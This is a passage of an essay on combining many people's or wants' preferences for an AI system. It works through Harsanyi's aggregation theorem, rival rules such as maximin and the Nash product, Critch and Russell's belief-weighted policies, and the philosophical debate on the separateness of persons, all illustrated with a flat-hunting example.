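In the fruit example, we assumed weights of 0.5. The group could instead value a banana for Jo at 0.9 and a banana for Kim at 0.1 without breaking any of Harsanyi's premises. We could hide the weights by multiplying them into each person's utilities, since the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, but the group would still count Jo nine times as much as Kim.

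*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* restates the theorem for an AI that serves many people, and concludes that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem still doesn't determine the weights. As with Ana's wants, different positive weights can make A, B or C win. The theorem excludes only the fourth flat, which is worse than B for everyone.

A weaker version of the third premise, which applies only when everyone is indifferent, doesn't require the weights to be positive. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers this version because it lets a group give negative weight to a sociopath's preferences.

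### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Harsanyi adds up numbers that describe people's choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to think that those numbers measure welfare.

Suppose each flatmate's welfare is the square root of their score. Lee's welfare is then 1 in flat B, 2 in A and 3 in C, so A is halfway between the other two. Judged by Lee's choices between gambles, A is only three-eighths of the way from B to C, because Lee enjoys taking risks. If Jo and Kim enjoy risks in the same way, total welfare is 5.16 in A, 6.81 in B and 6.86 in C. The machine adds up the scores and picks B, but the flatmates would have slightly more total welfare in C.

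Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, developed the objection. Any numbers that put Jo's options in the right order represent Jo's preferences. Convenience is the only reason theorists choose the numbers whose averages predict Jo's choices between gambles. With other numbers, the formula for the group would not be a simple sum.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply to Sen by assuming the independent measure he asked for. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who already knows everyone's welfare, ranks risk-free outcomes by adding it up, and can extend this ranking to lotteries while obeying Harsanyi's second and third premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of people's utilities, but for risk-free outcomes it also follows the sum of their welfare. They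 prove that, if the outcomes are varied enough, the ranking can follow both sums only if welfare and utility are the same measure, apart from their zero points and units.

Sen's distinction runs into difficulty when each flatmate can choose between a certain score of 4.5 and a coin toss between 1 and 9. All three prefer the toss, which has an expected score of 5. But its expected welfare is only 2 each, compared with about 2.12 for the certain option, so a machine that maximised expected total welfare would overrule all three. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to measure welfare in Harsanyi's way, while those who think a machine should protect people from their own love of gambling can reject the third premise and keep Sen's distinction. Fleurbaey and Mongin also concede that their result allows unequal weights, which they regard as a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

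Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about words. Jeremy Bentham told people to add up welfare long before anyone had a clear way to say that one gain to a person was twice as large as another. According to Greaves, the word "welfare" did not yet pick out one of several possible measures, so there was no precise doctrine that Harsanyi failed to defend, and he could reasonably pick the measure based on gambles and ask whether utilitarianism was true on that reading. Greaves accepts the separate complaint about weights. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but he was not satisfied with the proposal that drew on it.

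None of this matters much in Ana's case, because a machine can find the flat she prefers without knowing whether her scores measure her welfare. But moving the flatmates from C to B requires specifying in what sense Jo and Kim gain more than Lee loses.

### Sum, lowest score and product

Two other rules are common in work on both people and machines. One, usually called *maximin*, chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The other multiplies the scores.

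| Rule | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 18 | 17 | B |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Product | 0 | 70 | 108 | C |

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, associate maximin with Rawls and say it reflects a strong desire for equality. Lee scores 1 in B, and nobody scores that low in C. If the rows are Ana's wants, there is no badly-off person to help, but she could still think that one serious fault spoils a flat. This is sensible if the fault is that she can't sleep there. As a general rule it is too extreme, because a flat that scored 3 on every row would beat C. Ana would give up 3 points of quiet and 6 points of commute to gain 1 point of cost. Few people would advise that, though some would defend the same move for the flatmates because Jo is the worst off in C.

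The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Nash considered people who can each refuse a deal, and showed that a few conditions on a reasonable agreement lead to the option with the highest product of gains. Each person's gain is how much better the deal is for them than no deal. This rule doesn't need a common unit, which would avoid much of the trouble with putting people on one scale. For example, doubling Lee's scores changes the products for B and C from 70 and 108 to 140 and 216, and C still wins.

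Unlike the sum, the product depends on where the scores start from. The table assumes that having no deal is worth 0 to everyone. If Jo could stay in a relative's spare room, and this was worth 1 to Jo, the machine would subtract 1 from each of Jo's scores. The products would then be 0 for A, 60 for B and 54 for C. The machine would choose B, which Jo prefers to C, because Jo has somewhere else to go. This may be a good prediction of what the flatmates would agree to, but it is less obviously fair. It also has no counterpart among Ana's wants, since a want has no alternative to fall back on if there is no deal. Ana might multiply her scores for a different reason, such as thinking a short commute is worthless if the flat is too noisy to live in.

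Maximin and the product both conflict with Harsanyi's premises. A coin toss between B and C gives Jo, Kim and Lee expected scores of 4.5, 8 and 5. The lowest is 4.5 and the product is 180, so the toss ranks above either flat under both rules. Under Harsanyi's second premise, a lottery can't be better than all of its prizes. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this premise in 1967, because a group may reasonably think it fairer to give people a chance than to choose a winner outright.

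The machine could instead score each flat separately and then take the average. Under maximin, the toss would score 1.5, halfway between B's 1 and C's 2. But this method would rank a guaranteed flat that scored 4, 7 and 4 above the toss, even though all three flatmates would rather toss the coin, which breaks the third premise. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum violates one of the theorem's premises in some cases.

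Jo, Kim and Lee may think this sacrifice is worth making, but it is much harder to see why Ana should make it. She will end up living in either B or C, and if she lives in B, her want for a short commute is no better satisfied because C had a fair chance of being chosen.

### One function for both kinds of conflict

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, look for a compromise between the sum and maximin. They want to use it both for conflicts between people and for conflicts between one person's values. Their method transforms each score before adding, so that low scores count for more. In their most successful version, the transformed score is:

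- ln(x + 1), if the score x is above 0
- 1 − e^(−x), if x is 0 or below

Each further gain above zero counts for less, while the penalty for falling below zero quickly becomes enormous. The rule still gives some weight to every improvement, whereas strict maximin counts only the lowest score. With the original flats, the totals are 4.01 for A, 5.17 for B and 5.35 for C, so C wins.

Smith and colleagues want zero to represent the result of doing nothing, which makes the choice of zero very important. If a score of 5 were as good as not renting, we would subtract 5 from every score, and the totals would be about −147 for A, −51 for B and −17 for C. C would still be the best flat, but renting none would score 0 and beat all three. Smith and colleagues worry that strict maximin would make a machine with dozens of objectives too reluctant to act, since almost any action is bad for at least one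 of them. Their rule should reduce this reluctance but doesn't remove it.

They justify the same formula in two ways. If the rows are moral theories, each of which might be correct, avoiding very low scores is a precaution against doing something terrible. If the rows are people, avoiding very low scores is a way of being fair to them. The formula carries over from theories to people, but the reason for using it has to change.

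The experiments test only the first kind of use. Simulated agents learned to move around small grids, with one reward for finishing a task and another for avoiding side effects. In one grid, an agent could finish in six moves by leaving doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by taking a detour. Leaving a door open carried a penalty, so the eight-move solution was best. Smith and colleagues found that their preferred function learned faster than the leading earlier method, which set a fixed threshold for side effects. This is useful evidence about balancing a task against its side effects, but it doesn't show how well the function would handle a conflict between Jo and Lee.

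### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Jo is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, Kim is 90% sure that it will be dry, and a machine can give a cake to one of them. Each values getting the cake at 1 and not getting it at 0. The machine could toss a coin, which is worth 0.5 to each. Or it could give the cake to Jo if it rains and to Kim if it is dry, which is worth 0.9 to each by their own beliefs.

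A machine with a single forecast and equal weights gives the bet and the coin toss the same score, even though both people prefer the bet. If it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, the bet scores 0.7 for Jo and 0.3 for Kim, for a total of 1, and the coin toss also totals 1. The totals are equal for any other forecast too.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a similar example with a sharper conflict. Two people disagree about the colour of a cake, and their robot can also cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to either person and half a cake is worth 20. Each expects 27 from a bet that gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, compared with 20 from sharing. But a robot with one forecast and equal weights would share the cake, because two halves are worth 40 and a whole cake only 30. With unequal weights, the robot would give the first person the whole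 cake only if that person had at least two-thirds of the weight, and would give it to the second only if the first had at most one-third. The bet requires the robot to do either, depending on the colour, so no fixed weights can produce it.

Critch and Russell consider a machine whose policy can't be made better for one person without being made worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. They prove that the machine must judge each person's prospects using that person's beliefs, and must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has since observed. If Jo and Kim start with equal weights and it rains, the machine multiplies Jo's weight by 0.9 and Kim's by 0.1, so Jo then counts nine times as much as Kim. When two people share all their beliefs, the machine multiplies their weights by the same number, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights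 as a special case.

The shift can be drastic. Suppose the machine makes a decision every day for ten days, and Jo and Kim stay as confident as before in each day's forecast. If it rains on six days, Jo's weight ends up 81 times Kim's. Jo was right only six times out of ten, but Kim did slightly worse and was just as overconfident.

Kim entered the arrangement voluntarily and expected to gain from it. Critch and Russell hope that such policies would make people, companies or even rival countries more willing to share one AI system instead of racing to build their own. They add that the parties would have to remain willing to uphold the agreement after the machine had settled their bets, and Kim might not be.

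There is also reason to doubt that the machine should respect this kind of agreement. Jo and Kim agree on the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and they can't both be right. In the version with the shared cake, anyone who used a single forecast would expect the bet to reduce the total from 40 to 30, whatever that forecast was. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. Pitis objects that settling bets between people gives worse results when the machine knows more than they do, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together. Critch and Russell assume that the people already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so their result covers the disagreements that remain after such efforts have failed.

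Ana normally avoids this problem. She may be wrong about whether a new railway line will open near flat C, but her wants for quiet and for a short commute both rely on the same forecast. Her wants would need something like bets only if she really had inner parts with their own beliefs about the world, as Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar suppose.

### Different attitudes to waiting

Another condition can fail for one person as easily as for a group. In an example from Pitis, somebody chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, but each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth only 0.3 today, but loses just a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Adding up both kinds of value gives the following totals:

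| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the table will look the same, so it will again seem best to put off work for a day. Someone who follows the best plan each morning will play forever, which is the worst option in the table.

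Pitis proves that this happens more generally. Suppose a machine has to combine several wants or people that may discount the future at different rates. Its ranking should obey the expected utility axioms and the version of the Pareto condition that covers only indifference. It should also be consistent over time, so that what it prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer when tomorrow comes. A rule that ignores what has already happened can't guarantee all this while giving every want or person some influence. A weighted sum would have to discount everything at a single rate, but its parts may discount at different rates.

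Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After one day, the machine multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. Working from the second day onwards is then worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing for one more day and then working is worth 2.68. So the machine sticks to its plan, and it only needs to store one extra number for each want.

The same calculation applies to a household robot that serves a couple, and Pitis sees no reason to assume that they would be equally patient. Suppose Jo discounts the future as play does in the example, and Kim discounts it as work does. If the robot starts by giving them equal weight, after ten days it will give Jo only about 1/360 as much weight as Kim. When the tenth day comes, Jo will care about it as much as anyone cares about today, but the robot will almost ignore Jo's wants because on the first day Jo cared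 very little about the tenth. Someone who stops putting off work loses some play but gets the benefits of the work, whereas Jo's loss mostly benefits Kim.

Pitis recognises the related problem that a perfectly consistent machine would let its first users decide for everyone who came later. He argues that people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences, and proposes letting the influence of past weights fade. He tests this on a person who gradually comes to prefer playing only once in a while. If past weights have no influence, the person plays for five days before settling into playing every tenth day, and the plan is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. If past weights fade slowly, the person plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The highest possible value by the first day's standards is 3.2, so the first decision-maker gives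 up little to leave later ones some freedom. Somebody still has to choose how fast the influence of past weights should fade.

### Acting only where people agree

A machine might not need a rule that ranks everything. Korinek and Balwit distinguish between *direct alignment*, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, and *social alignment*, where it takes into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation system is directly aligned with its operator, Mark, but not socially aligned. Mark builds it to keep people on a social network, and it succeeds, but it also increases political polarisation, which Mark does nothing about.

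They would like a machine to follow society's complete ranking of the machine's options, but think that no such ranking exists in practice. People disagree, and Arrow's theorem shows that no satisfactory procedure can always combine their rankings into a single one. They propose that an AI system should instead follow the partial ranking that society does support, and they count the system as socially aligned if it never chooses against that ranking. For example, nearly everyone agrees that it is good to save lives and wrong to discriminate actively against minorities, so the system should respect these judgements even when its operator would prefer otherwise.

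If everyone has to agree, the machine can rule out the fourth flat, but it can't rank A, B and C. Korinek and Balwit expect this difficulty to grow with the size of the group, because larger groups agree on less. They suggest relaxing the standard slightly, for example to near-universal agreement.

If the rule required only two of the three flatmates to agree, the flats would form the same cycle that Ana ran into when she could only rank them. A higher threshold is safer, but cycles are still possible when there are many options. With 100 people and 100 options, every link in a cycle can have the support of 99 people. A machine that acted on near-universal agreement would still need a way to handle cycles, even if they were rare in practice.

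Korinek and Balwit distinguish two situations in which the partial ranking does not settle the choice. Sometimes people agree that others should be free to choose. For example, a company's AI system may take customers from a rival, and society accepts the rival's loss as part of fair competition. In other cases people remain in conflict, and any choice the system makes will be contentious. Korinek and Balwit leave these conflicts to governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions through which a society decides what it collectively prefers.

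Their proposal resembles Wang's method for detecting hard choices, which also leaves some options unranked. When that method leaves B and C unranked for Ana, the machine can hand the decision back to her. But handing a decision back to the flatmates returns it to the people who couldn't agree, and waiting for them to agree isn't neutral. If Jo can stay in a relative's spare room and Lee has nowhere to go, each week without a decision hurts Lee more than Jo.

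## Whether one person's loss can be made good by another's gain

When the machine adds up the scores and chooses flat B, Ana and Lee both get a miserable commute. Ana gets a cheap, quiet flat in return, but that doesn't compensate Lee, who cares only about the commute.

The *separateness of persons* is the idea that a gain to one person doesn't make good a loss to another. It is the main ethical objection to balancing people's interests as if they were one person's wants. Philosophers have mostly raised it against utilitarianism and its goal of the greatest total welfare.

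### Rawls's charge

The best-known version comes from Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first appeared in 1971. Rawls begins by explaining why utilitarianism is attractive, and reconstructs a line of thought that leads to it:

1. People may balance their own losses against their own gains, for example by accepting a sacrifice now for a greater advantage later.
2. Satisfactions at different moments make up a person's well-being. In much the same way, the satisfactions of its members make up a society's well-being.
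3. It is rational for a person to seek the greatest well-being over a whole life.
4. So a society should seek the greatest well-being over all its members.

Some utilitarians have welcomed the comparison. Rawls quotes J. J. C. Smart, who thought it rational to choose the pain of a dentist visit to prevent a toothache. Smart asked why it wasn't equally rational to choose a similar pain for Jones, if that were the only way to prevent Robinson's toothache.

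According to Rawls, the step from one person to a society relies on an imaginary impartial spectator, who sympathises perfectly with everyone and experiences their desires as if they were the spectator's own. Such a spectator could weigh Lee's commute against Kim's quiet just as Ana weighs her own, because the spectator, unlike any actual flatmate, would have both desires. Rawls concludes, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He argues that the right principle for regulating anything depends on what kind of thing it is, and that a society consists of distinct people with separate aims. We therefore have no reason to expect the principle for a society to be an extension of the principle for one person.

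Rawls's charge removes one reason for being a utilitarian and leaves open whether there are others. He calls the extension the most natural route to utilitarianism, though not the only one. In a footnote he says that, as far as he knows, no classical utilitarian clearly states that everyone's desires form a single system, though he finds hints of the idea in Henry Sidgwick and Francis Edgeworth. He also allows that people might choose some form of utilitarianism if they had to agree on principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He argues separately that they wouldn't.

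Robert Nozick used the same idea in 1974 to defend individual rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he argued that there is no social entity that could undergo a sacrifice for its own good, only individual people, and that whoever sacrifices one of them for the others is simply using that person. Thomas Nagel drew a more egalitarian conclusion. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) assigns numbers to one of Nagel's examples, in which a parent of two children must decide where to live. The first child would be at level 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the second would be at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The first child would gain more from the suburb than the second would lose, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, who is much worse off in either place.

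The idea that only a gain to the same person can make good a loss is too strict if taken literally. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) reports an argument by the philosopher David Brink that this principle would permit only changes that leave nobody worse off. The flatmates couldn't move from B to C, because Jo and Kim would lose, or from C to B, because Lee would. If they had nowhere to live, the principle wouldn't help them choose between B and C.

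Brink's alternative is that we shouldn't impose *unjustified* losses on one person to benefit others. This is much more plausible, but a utilitarian can agree and add that a loss is justified when it produces a larger total. To make progress, the critics need two trade-offs with the same gains and losses, one within a single life and one between lives, that call for different choices.

### The same risk for one person and for two

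Otsuka and Voorhoeve proposed such a pair in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009). In the first case, a patient has a 50% chance of developing a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable even to sit up for much of the time, and a 50% chance of developing a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk without difficulty. A stranger must give her one of two treatments before anyone knows which impairment she will get. One treatment works only on the very severe impairment and would let her sit up, though she would still need help to move around. The other works only on the slight impairment and would restore her to full health. The patient considers the two treatments equally worth having, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger could reasonably agree with her.

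The second case replaces the patient with a group of people who share her preferences. Half of them will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one, and the stranger can provide only one of the treatments. The average benefit per person is the same as before. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should now provide the treatment for the very severe impairment, and surveys suggest many people agree.

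They explain the difference by what the stranger could say to someone who loses out. If the patient got the treatment for the slight impairment and then developed the very severe one, the stranger could tell her that the choice had been a reasonable gamble for her sake. But the stranger would have to tell a member of the group with the very severe impairment that the choice had been for the sake of people who were already better off.

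Utilitarians have no reason to treat the two cases differently, because the expected benefits are the same. More surprisingly, the argument also threatens *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Derek Parfit compares this to altitude. Mountaineers find it harder to breathe the higher they are, even if nobody is lower down.

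Because of this extra weight, prioritarians would choose the treatment for the very severe impairment not only for the group but also for the single patient. They would do so even if she slightly preferred the other treatment, as long as the extra weight outweighed her preference.

Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, illustrate the problem with a case adapted from Nagel. In the city a disabled child would have a welfare of 40 and an able-bodied sibling 50. In the country they would have 20 and 90. The country has the higher total, 110 against 90. One prioritarian formula adds up the logarithms of people's welfare, which ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the figures, so it favours the city by 2,000 to 1,800. This is an attractive result for two siblings. But suppose there is only one child, who is equally likely to turn out disabled or able-bodied. The formula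 still favours the city, although the child's expected welfare is 45 there and 55 in the country, so a prioritarian would be choosing the worse prospect for the only person affected.

Some egalitarian views have the same difficulty. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2012) shows this with two children, Albert and Bob. Both have poor sight and a welfare of 0.8, on a scale where excellent sight gives 1. In each of two cases, one of two equally likely outcomes will occur naturally unless a stranger intervenes. In the first case, only Albert's sight can change. In the second, Bob may gain and Albert may lose. The table uses a loss of 0.15, taken from a simplified version in *Priority and Desert* (Rendall 2013).

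| If the stranger does nothing | First outcome | Second outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: Albert | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Case 1: Bob | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Case 2: Albert | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Case 2: Bob | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the stranger intervenes, both children stay at 0.8. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that the stranger can justify exposing Albert to a larger loss in case 1 than in case 2, because in case 1 the risk is for Albert's own sake. But apart from which child is which, the two cases have the same possible outcomes. In the first outcome, one child is at 1 and the other at 0.8, and in the second, one is at 0.65 and the other at 0.8. Each outcome therefore has the same total and the same inequality in both cases. A rule that ranks outcomes only by such features must treat the cases alike, however much weight it gives to equality or to the worse off.

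The example also shows that what is special about the one-person case is not always that the person is compensated for a loss. Ana is certain to get a quieter flat in return for her longer commute, but if Albert's gamble fails in case 1, he gets nothing in return. He is then no better compensated than he would be in case 2, though the gain he missed in case 1 would have been his own rather than a stranger's.

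### Replies from prioritarians

Porter thinks the judgement about the single patient is much less obvious than Otsuka and Voorhoeve suppose. A stranger who chose the treatment for the very severe impairment would be protecting her from a life almost entirely in bed, and it doesn't seem strange to find this more important than curing a slight difficulty with walking. If prioritarians don't share the intuition that the stranger may be indifferent between the treatments, they have no reason to change their view.

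He also argues that the objection is misnamed. Prioritarians already respond to the separateness of persons when they refuse to let a small gain to the well-off outweigh a slightly smaller loss to the badly off. With only one patient, there are no separate persons to ignore. So the complaint must be that prioritarians ignore the unity of a single life, since they disregard that the same person stands to gain and to lose.

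Porter doubts that this fact must always count. Suppose Emma has killed someone and, according to some theory of punishment, deserves ten years in prison. A judge could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. The gamble has an expected sentence of only seven and a half years, and Emma would both run the risk and receive any gain. Supporters of the theory would still give her ten years. Prioritarians could similarly hold that justice is about protecting people from bad outcomes, even when a gamble would be in their interests. This shows that the position is coherent, but it is less persuasive as a guide to helping Ana, because a flat, unlike a punishment, is primarily for the benefit of the person who receives it.

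Parfit attacks the contrast more directly. He imagines that Tom is equally likely to be at level 10 (very bad) or level 80 (very good). We can either raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, or from 80 to 91 if he is well off, and we can't ask him which he prefers. The second option gives him an expected level of 50.5, compared with 50 for the first. In another case, one of two people, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can either raise the worse-off person to 20 or the better-off person to 91.

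Otsuka thinks we should help the badly off person when there are two people, Tom and Ted. But Tom's prospects are the same whether he is alone or Ted is there too. In either case, if we chose the larger benefit and Tom turned out to be badly off, we could tell him that our choice had given him the better prospect. Parfit asks why this should answer Tom's complaint when he is alone but not when Ted is there. Otsuka replies that Tom and Ted have conflicting claims, whereas Tom has nobody to compete with when he is alone. Parfit isn't satisfied, because Tom's complaint, that he was very badly off and we didn't help him, is the same in both cases.

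He has a further argument about what the difference between one-person and two-person cases could be. Jack, who is 40, will live to 70 if he has a safe treatment. A risky one would give him an even chance of living to 90 or only to 60. Suppose we judge that his possible gain of twenty years only just outweighs his possible loss of ten. In the matching two-person case, the safe treatment would let both Jack and Jill live to 70. With the risky one, it is equally likely that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would say that Jill's possible gain no longer outweighs Jack's possible loss.

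This claim must be about what we ought to do, not about how good the outcomes are. If it were about outcomes, twenty extra years for Jack would have to be better than twenty extra years for Jill. Parfit points out that this can't be right, since Jill matters as much as Jack.

Parfit thinks prioritarians can accept it in that form by giving priority to people with poor prospects as well as to people who end up badly off. When only Jack is at risk, the gamble raises his life expectancy from 70 to 75 and leaves Jill's at 70. In the case with two people, it lowers Jack's to 65 and raises Jill's to 80. The total is 145 years in both cases, but Jack's prospect in the second is worse than anyone's in the first, which gives prioritarians a reason to reject the gamble there.

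Parfit's proposal gives the result that Otsuka and Voorhoeve wanted, but Rendall objects that Parfit doesn't explain why prospects should matter in themselves. If Jack lives to 70, it isn't clear why the earlier expectation that he would live only to 65 should also count against the choice.

Agmon and Hitchens defend prioritarianism in a way that fits Ana's situation better. Most prioritarians don't think welfare is all that matters, and they can also value people's autonomy. When a choice affects only one person, we have some reason to choose as that person would, even if this means taking a risk. No such reason applies when two people want different things. This would explain why the cases differ while still allowing prioritarians to give extra weight to the worse off.

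Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to block this reply by stipulating that the child is too young to have well-informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens respond that the stranger could then know what was good for the child only if the same things were good for everybody, whatever they wanted, which many prioritarians don't believe. A machine that helps an adult rarely faces this difficulty, because it can ask the adult what they want.

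### Competing claims

Otsuka and Voorhoeve prefer a view on which the people affected have claims of different strengths. In Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's version, the *Competing Claims View*, people have a claim only if their interests are at stake. Their claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are than those whose interests conflict with theirs. When only Albert's sight can change, only he has a claim, so a good enough gamble is easy to justify. When Bob stands to gain from Albert's risk, Albert's claim to protection is stronger because he would end up worse off than Bob whatever happened.

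The view sensibly implies that Lee seems to have the strongest claim in the choice between B and C. Lee has 8 points at stake, compared with 5 for Jo and 4 for Kim. Lee would also be the worst off in B, with a score of 1, while Jo would be the worst off in C, with a score of 2. But Jo and Kim both have claims in favour of B, and Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey say explicitly that their sketch doesn't settle whether or how to combine those claims. As before, comparing claims one at a time favours C. If the machine adds them up, it has to decide how much extra weight Lee's claim deserves.

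Rendall would add up gains and losses across people, but he proposes weighting each person's welfare by the strength of their claim, so that a benefit to someone who has less than a fair share improves the world more. The weights therefore depend on how everyone else is doing. In a one-person choice there is nobody to compare Ana with, so her claim doesn't change the ranking of her flats.

### A claim to a chance

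People who lose out may also object that they never had a chance of winning. Suppose Jo and Kim have settled on a flat, but only one of its bedrooms gets sun. They would enjoy that room equally, and neither has a better claim to it. The machine could give it to Jo, or it could toss a coin. Under Harsanyi's condition that a lottery can't be better than all of its prizes, tossing a coin would be no better than giving the room to Jo.

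Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives Kim a fair chance. Temkin makes a similar point about whole societies by comparing two imaginary ones that are equally unequal. In the first, people's positions depend entirely on the families they are born into. In the second, a lottery at birth gives every baby the same chance of any position. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey report that Temkin considers the second substantially unfair, but less unfair than the first.

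Diamond's example doesn't necessarily refute Harsanyi's condition. One response, which Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey take from John Broome, is to describe the results more fully. If Kim loses a fair toss, Kim has no sun but has had a chance. If the machine gives the room to Jo without a toss, Kim has neither. These are different outcomes, so someone who values fairness can rank the toss higher without violating expected utility theory. But the machine then needs information about what each flatmate could have had, as well as their final scores.

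It isn't clear how much a chance is worth once someone has lost. The philosopher David Wasserman thinks that tossing a coin matters only because it ensures and shows impartiality. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey test this idea with a choice between two treatments for Albert and Bob, who are both going blind. The first would certainly leave Albert at 1 and Bob at 0.65. The second would leave one of them at 0.95 and the other at 0.6, with equal chances for each. Everyone knows that the doctor is unbiased, so on Wasserman's view there is no reason to choose the gamble. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think that equal chances are a further part of fairness, which gives the doctor some reason to choose it, though perhaps not enough.

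Rendall raises a problem for anyone who thinks unequal chances are bad in themselves. If Bob's existence makes it worse for Albert to have better prospects than Bob, it could change which operation is best for Albert. This could happen even if Bob lived in another galaxy and the doctor could do nothing for him. The Competing Claims View avoids this problem because Bob has no claim when his interests aren't at stake.

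Parfit agrees that people can have a claim to an equal chance. In his example, Jack and Jill are both 40, and we can save only one of them, who will then live to 80. He thinks we should toss a coin if there is time. This gives each of them a life expectancy of 60. He reaches this conclusion by giving priority to people with poor prospects, without assuming that inequality is bad.

### The case for adding people up

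The defenders of addition have more to say than that large totals are good. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, considers several interpretations of separateness and argues that none of them gives us a reason to reject aggregation between people. One common complaint is that adding up welfare ignores how it is distributed. Hirose gives an example of a rule for two people that is both aggregative and egalitarian:

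value = ½ × (the sum of their welfare) − ¼ × (the gap between them)

With Agmon and Hitchens's figures for two siblings, subtracting the penalty for inequality from total welfare gives 45 − 2.5 = 42.5 for the city and 55 − 17.5 = 37.5 for the country. This rule favours the city, whereas a simple sum favours the country. The rule counts the worse-off child's welfare three times as much as the better-off child's, but it still adds the two together, so one can object to ignoring distribution without objecting to aggregation.

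Hirose uses the word "aggregation" broadly enough to include many rules that utilitarians would reject. According to *Moral Aggregation*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he excludes leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Leximin would prefer a flat that scored 2.1 on every row to C, which scores 2, 6 and 9, because a tenth of a point for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to the others. If the flat scored exactly 2 on every row, leximin would prefer C. Hirose's kind of aggregation rules out such sudden reversals. His conclusion is therefore compatible with giving Lee a good deal of extra weight.

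Hirose also points out that we can reach a utilitarian conclusion from each person's point of view. A utilitarian could claim that every flatmate would choose B if they had an equal chance of being Jo, Kim or Lee, rather than that a larger total makes the world better. B's expected score would then be 6, compared with 5.67 for C. This argument doesn't require merging the flatmates into one person, and Harsanyi used it to defend utilitarianism in addition to his theorem.

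Parfit thinks this kind of argument assumes too much. Suppose someone imposes a great burden on you to give small benefits to many people who are much better off. It wouldn't be enough for them to reply that you would have agreed out of self-interest if you'd had an equal chance of being anyone. In the argument, people are impartial because they don't know who they are, which turns a conflict between them into a gamble for one person. Lee can object that nobody took this gamble, and that it's already settled who gains and who loses.

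Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, defends a less demanding position. He thinks a form of utilitarianism can respect separateness if it adds up people's interests but gives priority to the worse off. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons*, replies that such priority only appears to take the distinction between people seriously, because it is insensitive both to choices made for one person's own sake and to competing claims. But someone who accepts Porter's defence of the single patient's treatment will think Brink's position survives this objection. Their disagreement is largely about one-person cases, and Lee's case involves more than one person.

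Richard Chappell's *Competing Claims and Separate Persons* (2012) disagrees with the critics and distinguishes two kinds of consequentialist, meaning someone who judges actions by how good their results are. One kind values only the total welfare and treats people as a means to it. The other values each person separately. Someone who exchanges one £10 note for two others has no reason to miss the first, but a rescuer who saves two children and has to leave a third has good reason to grieve for the third, even if the choice was right. Chappell thinks consequentialists can and should take the second attitude. He accepts that this changes what we should care about and regret, but not which actions are right.

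Chappell (2025) argues in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* that five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, if all else is equal, and that only views with this implication fully respect separateness. If each victim matters independently, the fifth death is as great a loss as the first, and it would be odd to discount it because four other people were tortured too. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that separateness forbids counting people. It also shows that adding losses across people needn't start from one person's choices.

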